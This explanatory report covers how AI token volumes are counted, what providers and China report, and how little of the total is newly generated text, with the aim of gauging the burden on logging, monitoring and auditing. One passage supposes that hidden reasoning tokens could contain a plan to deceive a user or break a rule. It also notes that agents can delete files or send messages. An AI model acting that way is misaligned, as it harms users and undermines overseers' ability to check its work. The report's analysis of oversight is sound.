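# How much text AI systems generate, and what the volume means for monitoring and oversight

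## Tokens and how AI companies count them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read and write text in small units called tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. AI companies price their services per million tokens, and they also use tokens to limit the length of requests and report traffic. The published totals have reached quadrillions of tokens a month (a quadrillion is 10^15). No workforce could read that much text, which raises the question of whether anyone can monitor what AI systems write. However, the totals overstate the amount of new text, because a large part of the count is text that a model has already read, often many times over.

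### How text becomes tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model receives it. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 100,000 entries or more, and each entry has a number. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, finds the two units that most often appear next to each other in a large body of sample text, joins them into a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up with their own entries, while rare words remain split into pieces. The model receives and produces only numbers, and the tokenizer turns its output back into text.

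OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the sentence "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Spaces are usually grouped with the word that follows them. The words "is" and "great" are common enough to be single tokens, but "tiktoken", the name of OpenAI's tokenizer software, is split into three. A newer OpenAI vocabulary also produces six tokens but splits the name differently, into "t", "ikt" and "oken".

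Rules of thumb work well enough for ordinary English. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates a token with about four characters, which take up four bytes of storage in plain English, or three quarters of a word, which is 1.33 tokens per word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words.

Languages other than English can need many more tokens for the same content. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared token counts for 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations into Indian languages, using nine public tokenizers. With OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times and Santali, in its own script, 13.7 times. Developers build vocabularies mostly from English text, so a tokenizer has few entries for other scripts and falls back on single characters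 or bytes. Applying the English conversion to a token total therefore overstates the amount of content when much of the text is in Hindi or Odia.

The count also changes when a company replaces its tokenizer. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4's older tokenizer, while the English count barely changed with the newer one. Anthropic stated that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, measured 1.46 times as many on one long set of instructions (7,335 against 5,039) but only 1.08 times as many on a 30-page PDF. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, used its own traffic in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* and puts the increase at 32 to 34% for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. A company's reported volume can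 therefore rise by a third when the amount of text stays the same. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this because, as Arimbur and colleagues note, neither Claude nor Gemini has a public tokenizer. Anyone counting tokens for those models has to use the company's own counting service.

### Images, sound and video

Models that accept images and audio also convert them into tokens, though these tokens don't correspond to words. Google counts a small image as 258 tokens and divides larger images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels, each counted as 258 tokens. It counts audio as 32 tokens a second, or 115,200 an hour. A person speaking at 150 words a minute says about 9,000 words in an hour. A transcript of that speech would be 12,000 tokens, so the recording takes nearly ten times as many tokens.

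The number of tokens per second of video depends on the settings. Google's documentation gives 263 in one place and about 100 or 300, depending on resolution, in another. At 300 tokens a second, an hour-long lecture comes to 1.08 million tokens. The same lecture might come to 108,000 in a mode where the model loads only the stretches it needs to answer the question. Popular comparisons convert a company's whole token count into words or books, as if all of these tokens were prose.

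### Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens

Input tokens are everything the model receives with a request. They include the user's question, which is often the smallest part, along with the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents, and the formatting that marks where each message starts and ends. Output tokens are everything the model generates in response.

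Many current models write out intermediate working before they answer, in what are called reasoning tokens. Users often never see these tokens, but customers pay for them as output. A sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. The visible answer had only 162 tokens, perhaps 120 words, so about 86% of the output was hidden. On hard problems, the reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

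Cached tokens count as input, but the provider reuses computation from a recent request instead of processing them afresh. It can do this when both requests open with exactly the same text. The model still works from the whole text, but the cached tokens cost far less. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model: $8 per million fresh input tokens, $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache (a fortieth as much), and $40 per million output tokens.

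Since reasoning tokens already sit inside the output and cached tokens inside the input, tokens processed are simply input plus output.

### An agent that takes twenty steps

Repetition matters most with agents, programs that let a model work through a task in steps. At each step, the model specifies an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the program resends the entire history each time, with the latest result at the end.

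Suppose an agent starts from 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task. At each step the model generates 200 tokens, and each action returns a result of 1,000 tokens. The history then grows by 1,200 tokens a step, and the input at step *k* is 5,000 + 1,200 × (*k* − 1). Over twenty steps the input adds up to

20 × 5,000 + 1,200 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 100,000 + 1,200 × 190 = 328,000 tokens.

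The output is 20 × 200 = 4,000 tokens, which makes 332,000 tokens processed.

| Step | Input at this step | Output at this step | Processed so far | Generated so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 200 | 5,200 | 200 |
| 2 | 6,200 | 200 | 11,600 | 400 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 200 | 19,200 | 600 |
| 10 | 15,800 | 200 | 106,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 27,800 | 200 | 332,000 | 4,000 |

The meter recorded 83 tokens for every token the model wrote. A third quantity, the length of the transcript with each piece of text counted once, is 28,000 tokens. It consists of the 5,000 tokens at the start, 19 results of 1,000 tokens each (the last step ends in an answer and returns no result), and the 4,000 tokens generated. A person checking everything the agent saw and did would have to read about 21,000 words, whereas the number of tokens processed is equivalent to about 250,000 words.

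The gap widens as tasks get longer, because the repeated part grows with the square of the number of steps. If the same agent takes forty steps instead of twenty, the tokens it generates double to 8,000, but the tokens it processes increase nearly three and a half times, to 1,144,000.

Caching lowers the cost of re-reading but doesn't change the token count. Some 300,000 of the run's 328,000 input tokens are re-reads. If they all come from the cache, the whole run costs about 50 cents at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2, and the re-reads account for 6 cents of that, despite being 90% of all the tokens. The number of tokens processed is therefore a poor guide to the computing work as well as to the amount of writing. Storing the conversation on the provider's side, so that the customer need not send it again, doesn't reduce the count either. Google offers this option, and its usage figures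 for the second turn still include the first turn's tokens. Compaction does reduce the count, because the agent replaces a long conversation history with a short summary once the history passes some limit. Codex now does this automatically, according to Bolin.

Real coding agents carry far more history than the one in the example. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions as a server workload, reports that the median step re-reads about 119,000 tokens, adds 875 new ones and generates 214. The cache supplied 95.7% of the tokens it could have supplied, and most misses came when a person paused to read and type for so long that the stored text expired. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which studied agents repairing software bugs, similarly found that re-reads made up 96% of the input of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

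*CacheWise* (2026) found about 21 times as many input tokens per output token in coding-agent traffic as in chatbot traffic. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent's task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mainly because of input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper examined more closely, re-reading used the most tokens in every phase of the work. It also cost the most in every phase, because that model's cache discount is smaller than Fable 5.2's and the tasks ran long. When a company's customers move from chatting to running agents, the number of tokens it reports processing will rise steeply, but the amount of new text may rise much less.

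Tokens "processed" and tokens "generated" are different measurements, so a headline that swaps one word for the other can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has spoken of "monthly tokens processed across our surfaces". Thompson (2026), who compiles estimates of AI output, takes "processed" to mean input plus output and "generated" to mean output alone. This is the natural reading, but Thompson infers it from the wording and cites no definition from Google.

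### What providers report with each request

The companies do not have to guess at the split, because their systems return a usage record with each response. The field names below come from the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Responses and Chat Completions are two interfaces that customers' programs use to reach OpenAI's models.

| Provider | Input fields | Output fields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
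| OpenAI, Responses | `input_tokens`, including `cached_tokens` | `output_tokens`, including `reasoning_tokens` | `total_tokens` |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | `prompt_tokens` | `completion_tokens` | `total_tokens` |
| Anthropic | `input_tokens`, `cache_creation_input_tokens`, `cache_read_input_tokens` | `output_tokens` | the sum of the fields |
| Google | `total_input_tokens`, `total_cached_tokens`, `total_tool_use_tokens` | `total_output_tokens`, `total_thought_tokens` | `total_tokens` |

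AI companies can use the same name for different token counts. OpenAI's `input_tokens` covers the whole input, cached or not. Anthropic's covers only the input after the last cached passage, and Anthropic warns customers not to treat it as the total. In one of Anthropic's sample records, `input_tokens` is 2,048, but another 1,800 tokens were read from the cache and 248 were written to it, so the total input was 4,096. For an agent that caches everything, the field can be near zero even when the model is processing a hundred thousand tokens of input. Google lists a model's thinking tokens separately from those in its final answer, while OpenAI combines them in one count. Anyone who adds up fields with similar names across companies will undercount Anthropic's input and may undercount Google's output.

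Recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, so a reasoning token counts as output when the model writes it and again as input at each later step that reads it from the cache.

### Logging, monitoring and auditing

Three kinds of oversight use these streams of text, and people tend to confuse them in everyday speech. Logging means recording requests, outputs and actions so that someone can examine them later. Monitoring means examining outputs or actions, as they happen or soon after, to find harmful or unintended behaviour. Auditing means examining records or systems after the fact to check whether a claim is true or a duty was met, and the auditor is often an outsider. With the twenty-step agent, logging would save the transcript, a monitor might catch a dangerous command at step 12 before the program ran it, and an auditor might check a year later whether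 the company had kept and checked such transcripts.

Writers on AI governance make similar distinctions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures, each with more and less intrusive versions. Logs come first in practice, since people use them to trace a problem back to its source, as the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) points out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit more strictly than everyday usage does. A third party must verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information, so an outsider's test of a public chatbot would not qualify.

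In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) sorts twenty ways of governing models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production. Ansari cautions that requests are numerous and often come from programs rather than people, and that inspecting individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that watching a company train a model does not. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that agents can be easier to follow than human workers because developers can design them to record everything they do, but that they work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

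Logging costs more with every byte stored, and monitoring costs more with every token that a person or a machine has to read in time to act on it. Auditors can often work from a sample, so the total volume may matter less to them than whether the records exist and whether the company will hand them over.

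## How many tokens companies and countries report

Companies mostly release token counts at product launches and in announcements to investors, and the counts cover different periods. Google reports its company-wide total by the month but reports traffic through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to call a model, by the minute. OpenAI also reports by the minute, while Chinese companies and agencies report by the day. The table converts all counts to trillions of tokens per 30-day month (43,200 minutes). Where a company said "more than" or "nearly" a round number, the table uses that number.

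| Who, and what the count covers | Date | As reported | Trillion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion a month | 9.7 |
| | May 2025 | 480 trillion a month | 480 |
| | June 2025 | 980 trillion a month | 980 |
| | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 |
| | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3,200 |
| Google, model APIs only | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 302 |
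| | Early 2026 | 10 billion a minute | 432 |
| | April 2026 | 16 billion a minute | 691 |
| | May 2026 | 19 billion a minute | 821 |
| | July 2026 | 22 billion a minute | 950 |
| | October 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 1,382 |
| OpenAI, APIs only | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 259 |
| | March 2026 | 15 billion a minute | 648 |
| Microsoft, cloud AI platform | March 2025 | 50 trillion a month | 50 |
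| ByteDance, Doubao models | May 2025 | 16.4 trillion a day | 492 |
| | December 2025 | 50 trillion a day | 1,500 |
| Fireworks, models run for other firms | October 2025 | 10 trillion a day | 300 |
| China, National Data Administration | March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 4,200 |
| China, CAICT (state academy) | June 2026 | 500 trillion a day | 15,000 |

Adding up the rows would count some traffic twice. The Chinese totals presumably include ByteDance's tokens, and Google's company-wide total presumably includes its API traffic. Microsoft's cloud also runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Google's 3.2 quadrillion, OpenAI's 648 trillion and the lower of the two Chinese totals, all from spring 2026, should hardly overlap, and they add up to about 8 quadrillion tokens a month. This sum leaves out ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, so the true volume was higher if the companies and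 agencies counted correctly.

### Google

Google has the longest public series of token counts. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), an edited transcript of a speech at the company's developer conference, reports the tokens processed each month "across our surfaces", meaning in all of Google's products. The monthly total was 9.7 trillion in spring 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. It grew about fiftyfold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second.

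Google's monthly token count grew unevenly. The AI news site The Decoder reported more than 980 trillion tokens for June 2025 in *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total*. When Google announced 1.3 quadrillion that October, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* pointed out that growth had slowed since June. The two figures imply growth of about 7% a month. Growth then averaged about 14% a month, bringing the count to 3.2 quadrillion by the following May.

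Google has said little about what makes up the total. In May 2026 its model APIs handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 821 trillion a month, roughly a quarter of the total. The AI tools used by Google's own programmers account for a smaller but fast-growing part. According to Pichai, they processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by May. At that rate, the tools process as many tokens in just over three days as all of Google's products handled in a month two years earlier.

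If the company-wide total includes both of those, about 2.3 quadrillion tokens a month remain for Search, the Gemini app and everything else. The most widely used of these features is AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, with 2.5 billion monthly users. Divided among that many people, the remainder is about 30,000 tokens, or 23,000 words, per person per day. People don't type or read that much in a search engine, so most of the tokens must be either text they never see, such as hidden reasoning and web pages the model reads before it writes a summary, or images, sound and video.

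The API series is more useful for following growth because Google updates it every quarter. Google reported 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, and Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gave more than 10 billion a quarter later. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put the figure at about 22 billion in July, up from 16 billion in the spring. By late October it was nearly 32 billion, about four and a half times the level a year before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. At that rate, the APIs alone carry more tokens than all of Google's products did in October 2025.

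The description of this series has changed. The two earliest figures were for "direct API use by our customers", whereas Pichai's remarks in May and July 2026 refer to "our model APIs". If the newer phrase includes traffic that the older one excluded, some of the growth comes from the change in definition.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, and within two weeks the model had processed more than 100 trillion tokens through the APIs, according to NDTV Profit. That is about 5 billion tokens a minute, close to a sixth of the October rate for all of Google's models.

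Google's latest company-wide total is from May. The API rate rose by about two thirds between May and October. If Google's other token use had grown at the same rate, the total would have reached about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month. The actual total may well be lower, because the Gemini app gained only about 5% more users between July and October, while API traffic rose by 40%.

### OpenAI and other companies

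OpenAI publishes figures for its APIs only. It reported 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and more than 15 billion when it announced a funding round on March 31, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The volume grew two and a half times in half a year, slightly faster than Google's over the same months, and the two companies' APIs were processing about the same number of tokens in spring 2026.

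Those numbers exclude ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users in March. OpenAI also didn't say whether the API figure includes its coding agent Codex, whose usage was growing by more than 70% a month at the time. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these announcements whether OpenAI as a whole processes more text than Google.

Microsoft told investors that it processed 50 trillion tokens in March 2025 and more than 500 trillion in the twelve months to June 2025. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has reported much larger numbers. It said its Doubao models processed 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025, slightly more than Google's daily rate for all products that month, and more than 50 trillion a day in December.

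Fireworks, an American company that runs openly available models for other businesses, reported more than 10 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, when OpenAI's APIs were handling 8.6 trillion. Fireworks is far smaller than OpenAI, so token volume is a poor measure of a company's size or revenue.

OpenRouter is more open than any of these, posting token counts for each model on a public rankings page, but the counts cover only the requests that customers send through its service. Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a company-wide total, which is a serious gap given how much coding-agent traffic runs on Claude.

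### China's two totals

China is unusual in having national figures. Its National Data Administration reported that the country's daily use had reached 140 trillion tokens in March 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, put daily use at about 500 trillion tokens in June. The first figure is somewhat more than Google processed per day that spring, and the second is nearly five times Google's volume.

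Growth alone would explain the difference only if volume had risen to more than three and a half times its level in three months, doubling about every seven weeks. The administration's count rose by 40% in the previous quarter, from 100 trillion a day at the end of 2025. Another quarter like that would have brought it to about 196 trillion in June. Google's API traffic has grown by about 40% to 60% a quarter over the past year, which is also far too slow.

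A whole country's traffic, which includes all its established uses, is unlikely to grow as fast as the CAICT figure requires. Traffic from Google's internal developer tools did grow that fast, rising sixfold in about two months, but that was one company's programmers adopting one new kind of tool.

Most of the gap more likely comes from a difference in what the two bodies count. The administration's total may rest mainly on the large cloud providers, since ByteDance's 50 trillion tokens a day in December would already have been half of it. A broader count could add models that companies run on their own machines, AI companies' internal use, or requests from customers abroad, any of which would raise the total even if usage stayed the same. Until the two bodies publish comparable figures, estimates for China in mid-2026 range from about 6 quadrillion tokens a month, if the administration's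 count kept growing at its earlier pace, to 15 quadrillion.

### A few very heavy users

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the company's heaviest internal user uses about 100 billion tokens a month. He added that someone outside the company uses even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. More than six years earlier, OpenAI's top user used about 100,000 tokens a month, a millionth as many.

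An OpenAI employee using 100 billion tokens a month would use 1.2 trillion in a year. Pichai told investors that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the year to July 2026, and just over 2,000 enterprises passed 100 billion, which the employee would use in a month. The employee would rank among Google's 500 or so largest cloud customers by token use.

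Other reports give higher figures. *奥尔特曼：OpenAI内部有人每月用掉约1000亿个词元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, mentions a screenshot showing 603 billion tokens in 30 days. It also cites a New York Times report of an OpenAI employee who used 210 billion in one week, about twice what Altman gave for the top user's month. That week may have been exceptional, or the two counts may treat cached input differently.

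One person using agents could process 100 billion tokens in a month. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* studied, the median step processed about 120,000 tokens, nearly all of them re-read from earlier steps. At that size, 100 billion tokens a month is one step every three seconds. If each step takes half a minute, ten agents running day and night could keep up that pace. Together they would write about 180 million new tokens a month, or 135 million words.

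Agentic work through Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens OpenAI uses internally each week, according to the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026).

The companies that use the most tokens use far more than the rest. Pichai said in May that top companies process about 1 trillion tokens a day. Google had 375 customers in May that processed at least that many in a year, and nearly 500 in July. Google hasn't published these customers' share of its traffic. If each processed only 1 trillion tokens a year, together they would account for about 7% of a year's API volume, but the real share must be much larger if even a few of them process close to a trillion a day.

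Given this concentration, a provider could learn what is happening in much of its traffic by looking closely at a few hundred accounts. The provider would learn much less about misuse this way, because a person asking for help with a crime may need only a few thousand tokens.

According to IT之家, Altman said that the average person in the world now uses about 100,000 tokens a month, as much as OpenAI's top user once did. For 8.2 billion people, that would be 820 trillion tokens a month. Google alone reported almost four times as much in May, so Altman's figure fits the published totals only if he meant OpenAI's own traffic or was speaking loosely.

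### Computing effort or use

Critics object that token totals measure how much work computers do and are a poor measure of how much people use AI. The Decoder made this objection to Google's figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens. Reasoning models generate extra tokens even for simple requests, so a company that switches its users to one will report far more tokens even if the number of users and questions stays the same. The site cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it.

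This effect could be strong enough to explain why Google's total doubled between May and June 2025, from 480 to 980 trillion tokens. Even with no new requests, the total would have grown that much if the requests behind 6.5% of May's tokens had moved to a model that uses 17 times as many tokens. This is only an illustration, because Google hasn't said how much traffic moved, but The Decoder also named reasoning models as a likely cause of the jump.

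Token counts can also fall while results improve. OpenAI changed the software around its model GPT-5.6 Sol so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and managed long histories better. Its score on a public set of ARC-AGI-3 reasoning tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, reports this result in *Building abundant intelligence* and writes that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake".

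Axios describes a culture of "tokenmaxxing" at some companies, where internal leaderboards rank employees by the number of tokens they use. These rankings give employees a reason to run agents even when the work isn't useful. Amazon has since shut down its internal ranking, and Uber limited its employees' AI use after its chief operating officer questioned whether the spending was worth it, as IT之家 reports.

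Longer reasoning does explain individual jumps in token counts, but it explains less of the longer trend. Between May 2025 and May 2026, daily requests in the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold, according to Pichai, while Google's tokens across all products grew by a factor of 6.7. The app's monthly users grew from 400 million to 900 million, so the average user was also making many more requests. The comparison between requests and tokens is inexact because the app is one product among many and Google doesn't publish its tokens separately. Still, the growth in requests makes it unlikely that longer reasoning caused most of that year's growth in tokens.

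The objection matters less for oversight than for investors, because a monitor has to examine text whether or not it was worth the customer's money. Reasoning tokens are new text, and a plan to deceive the user or break a rule might show up in them. A model that writes 17 times as much per request therefore produces 17 times as much text to check. An agent that someone runs only to climb a leaderboard also needs monitoring, because it can still delete files or send messages.

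An agent re-reads earlier text at every step, and each re-read adds to the reported total. But a monitor that kept its notes from the previous step needs to read only the newest thousand or so tokens.

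## How much of the reported volume is newly generated text

The published totals count tokens processed, so most of them may consist of text that a model read. Estimating the amount of new text takes one multiplication:

tokens generated = tokens processed × output share

The output share is output tokens divided by the total of input and output tokens. Companies rarely publish it, and it varies widely across the traffic samples researchers have studied, from 22% for a chatbot service in early 2025 to about 0.1% for one programmer's coding agent in 2026.

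### Traffic from many users

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of the question, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. The data included the length of each prompt and response but not the text. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and the average response grew from about 150 to 400, including reasoning tokens. Because both averages cover the same requests, they imply that output fell from about 9% of all tokens (150 of 1,650) to about 6% (400 of 6,400).

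Programming caused most of the growth in prompts. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 input tokens, and their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study.

The study found that more than half of all tokens went through reasoning models by late 2025, but that count includes everything those models read. It doesn't report what share of the output was reasoning, though it identifies reasoning as the main cause of longer responses. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* collected, reasoning made up 41% of the output tokens from OpenAI's Codex (36.8 million of 90.1 million). Claude Code's logs don't record reasoning separately.

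A second large sample gives almost the same output share as OpenRouter's. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published a complete year of request records from Chutes, a company that runs openly available models and customers' own versions of them. Between April 2025 and April 2026, its 6.12 billion requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.52 trillion output tokens, so output made up 6.6% of all tokens. The average request had about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens. The two samples may overlap, because OpenRouter passes requests on to companies like Chutes.

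In the Chutes records, the output share also fell within the year. The median response shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. Customers who joined later tended to send longer prompts. The output share also varied with the kind of model. Of three popular models that Nixon and colleagues compared, the one customers used heavily for coding agents generated the least text relative to its input, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the most.

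Neither sample represents the whole market. OpenRouter's customers include many hobbyists, and role-play accounts for about half of the tokens that its openly available models handle. The study also covers little use by large companies. Neither sample includes Google Search or the ChatGPT app, which could have quite different output shares.

### Chatbots and coding agents

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, once published the split between input and output tokens for its entire service. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures, which cover the website, app and API for 24 hours in late February 2025. Users and their programs sent 608 billion input tokens, and the models generated 168 billion output tokens, or 22% of the total. People were mostly chatting at the time, and DeepSeek had just released R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

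Coding agents have a far lower output share because they resend their history at every step. The 43 developers in *TraceLab* used 54.9 billion input tokens and 186.9 million output tokens over about eight months, an output share of 0.34%. Claude Code and Codex had the same share to two decimal places, although they come from different companies and Codex summarises its history far more often.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports on one developer's use of Claude Code over four weeks at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. The agent processed 15.31 billion input tokens and generated 20.2 million, so output made up 0.13% of the total. Fifty such developers would process about as many tokens in four weeks as DeepSeek's whole service did in that one day, but they would generate about 1 billion, compared with DeepSeek's 168 billion.

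The output share can be even lower late in a long session. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, studied a day of real traffic from three deployed agents. At step 261 of one session, the model read 166,721 tokens and wrote 151, less than a thousandth of the total. Some of what agents write only condenses their own session history. The coding agent in the study did this 3,170 times that day, in summaries averaging about 5,000 tokens.

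Re-reading explains most of the difference between these agents and ordinary traffic. Excluding cached input raises the output share to 7.4% in *TraceLab*'s data and to about 16% for the Pegatron developer, 99.3% of whose input was cached. Inefficient work adds to the re-reading. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's more expensive attempts at a problem involved more repeated views and edits of the same files, and that spending beyond a moderate amount improved accuracy little or not at all.

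A company's overall output share therefore depends on how much of its traffic comes from agents. Suppose output is 22% of chat tokens, as at DeepSeek, and 0.34% of coding-agent tokens, as in *TraceLab*. The overall share is then 11% if agents account for half of the tokens processed, and 4.6% if they account for four fifths.

### The 25% assumption

Where a company reports only a total, Thompson assumes three input tokens for every output token, so output makes up 25% of the total. Thompson describes this ratio as typical of chat and notes that coding agents use relatively more input. The 25% share is close to DeepSeek's 22% and was a reasonable guess for a chatbot company in early 2025, but it is about four times the share in the OpenRouter and Chutes data.

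Thompson's supporting calculation is weak. Thompson divides an estimate of OpenAI's output in autumn 2025, about 300 trillion tokens a month, by Google's total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens processed, and gets 23% output and 77% input. Because the calculation mixes two companies' figures, the result isn't the output share of either. Thompson also cites estimates that chat is about 5% input and 95% output, which contradicts the description of 75% input as typical of chat.

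Thompson suggests that Google's traffic is heavy on input because its search summaries and document assistants process long texts and produce short answers. That is plausible, and it would be a reason to expect an output share below 25%. Image, sound and video inputs would lower the share further, since they use many tokens and the answer is usually text. Hidden reasoning would raise the share.

### From tokens processed to tokens generated

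The table applies output shares of 5%, 6.5% and 25% to the main totals from spring and early summer 2026. The two large samples suggest 6.5%, the 5% share is slightly below that, and 25% is Thompson's assumption. The higher count for China is the June figure from TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

| Trillion tokens a month | Processed | Generated at 5% | Generated at 6.5% | Generated at 25% |
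|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2026 | 3,200 | 160 | 208 | 800 |
| China, lower count, March 2026 | 4,200 | 210 | 273 | 1,050 |
| China, higher count, June 2026 | 15,000 | 750 | 975 | 3,750 |
| Google, OpenAI's APIs and China's lower count | 8,000 | 400 | 520 | 2,000 |

The combined total in the last row works out to between 13 and 67 trillion new tokens a day. Using the higher count for China instead of the lower one raises the range to between 31 and 157 trillion.

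The lower half of each range is more likely. Both large samples put the output share at 6% to 7% and show it falling, and coding agents, which lower the share, have spread since the samples ended. Chat apps raise it, and neither sample includes the largest ones. A reasonable guess for mid-2026 is 5% to 10%, which would mean 400 to 800 trillion output tokens a month out of the combined total. The share could drop to about 2.5% if coding agents came to account for nine tenths of all tokens processed, even if the output share for chat matched DeepSeek's.

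### How much the world's chips could generate

Counting chips gives a separate estimate that doesn't rely on companies' announcements. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates how many output tokens per second Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI starts from 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips, which together supply roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that these chips sit in about 48,000 racks of 72 and that every rack runs Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It also requires that each user receive at least 35 tokens a second.

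A model answers a request in two phases. In the reading phase, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each of them in memory. The speed of this phase is limited by how fast the chips can calculate. In the writing phase, called decode, the model generates one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must load the model's parameters and the stored results from memory again, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

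Take requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and let *B* be the number of requests that a GB200 rack handles at once. Each request needs about 1 millisecond of calculation for reading and 0.5 for writing, so the batch needs 1.5 × *B* milliseconds. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and loading them takes about 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to do this once for each of the 1,000 tokens it writes, but one load serves every request in the batch. That adds up to 869 milliseconds, plus another 0.5 per request for loading the stored results. Since a rack can calculate for one batch while it loads memory for another, only the slower of the two processes counts:

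time per batch = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*) milliseconds

With few requests, memory is the bottleneck and extra requests add little time. The memory and calculation times are equal at *B* = 869, when a batch takes 1.3 seconds. Above that, calculation is the bottleneck and the rack generates 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 667,000 a second, however many requests it handles. Epoch AI also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This relieves the memory bottleneck but can't raise the limit set by calculation.

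Real systems are slower than these formulas predict. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which apparently has the same design, and concluded that chips achieve about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. It also added a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduce a GB200 rack's output to about 400,000 tokens a second, so the 27,000 GB200 racks together would generate about 11 billion. Adding the GB300 racks brings the total to roughly 20 billion.

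Longer prompts reduce this number sharply. The table shows Epoch AI's results for three request sizes. The output shares, the daily amounts and the last column are calculated from those results. The last column adds the input tokens that the chips would have to read.

| Input and output tokens per request | Output share | Output tokens a second | Output tokens a day | Tokens processed a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
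| 8,000 and 1,000 | 11% | 20 billion | 1.7 quadrillion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 3.8% | 6 billion | 520 trillion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.8% | 500 million | 43 trillion | 65 billion |

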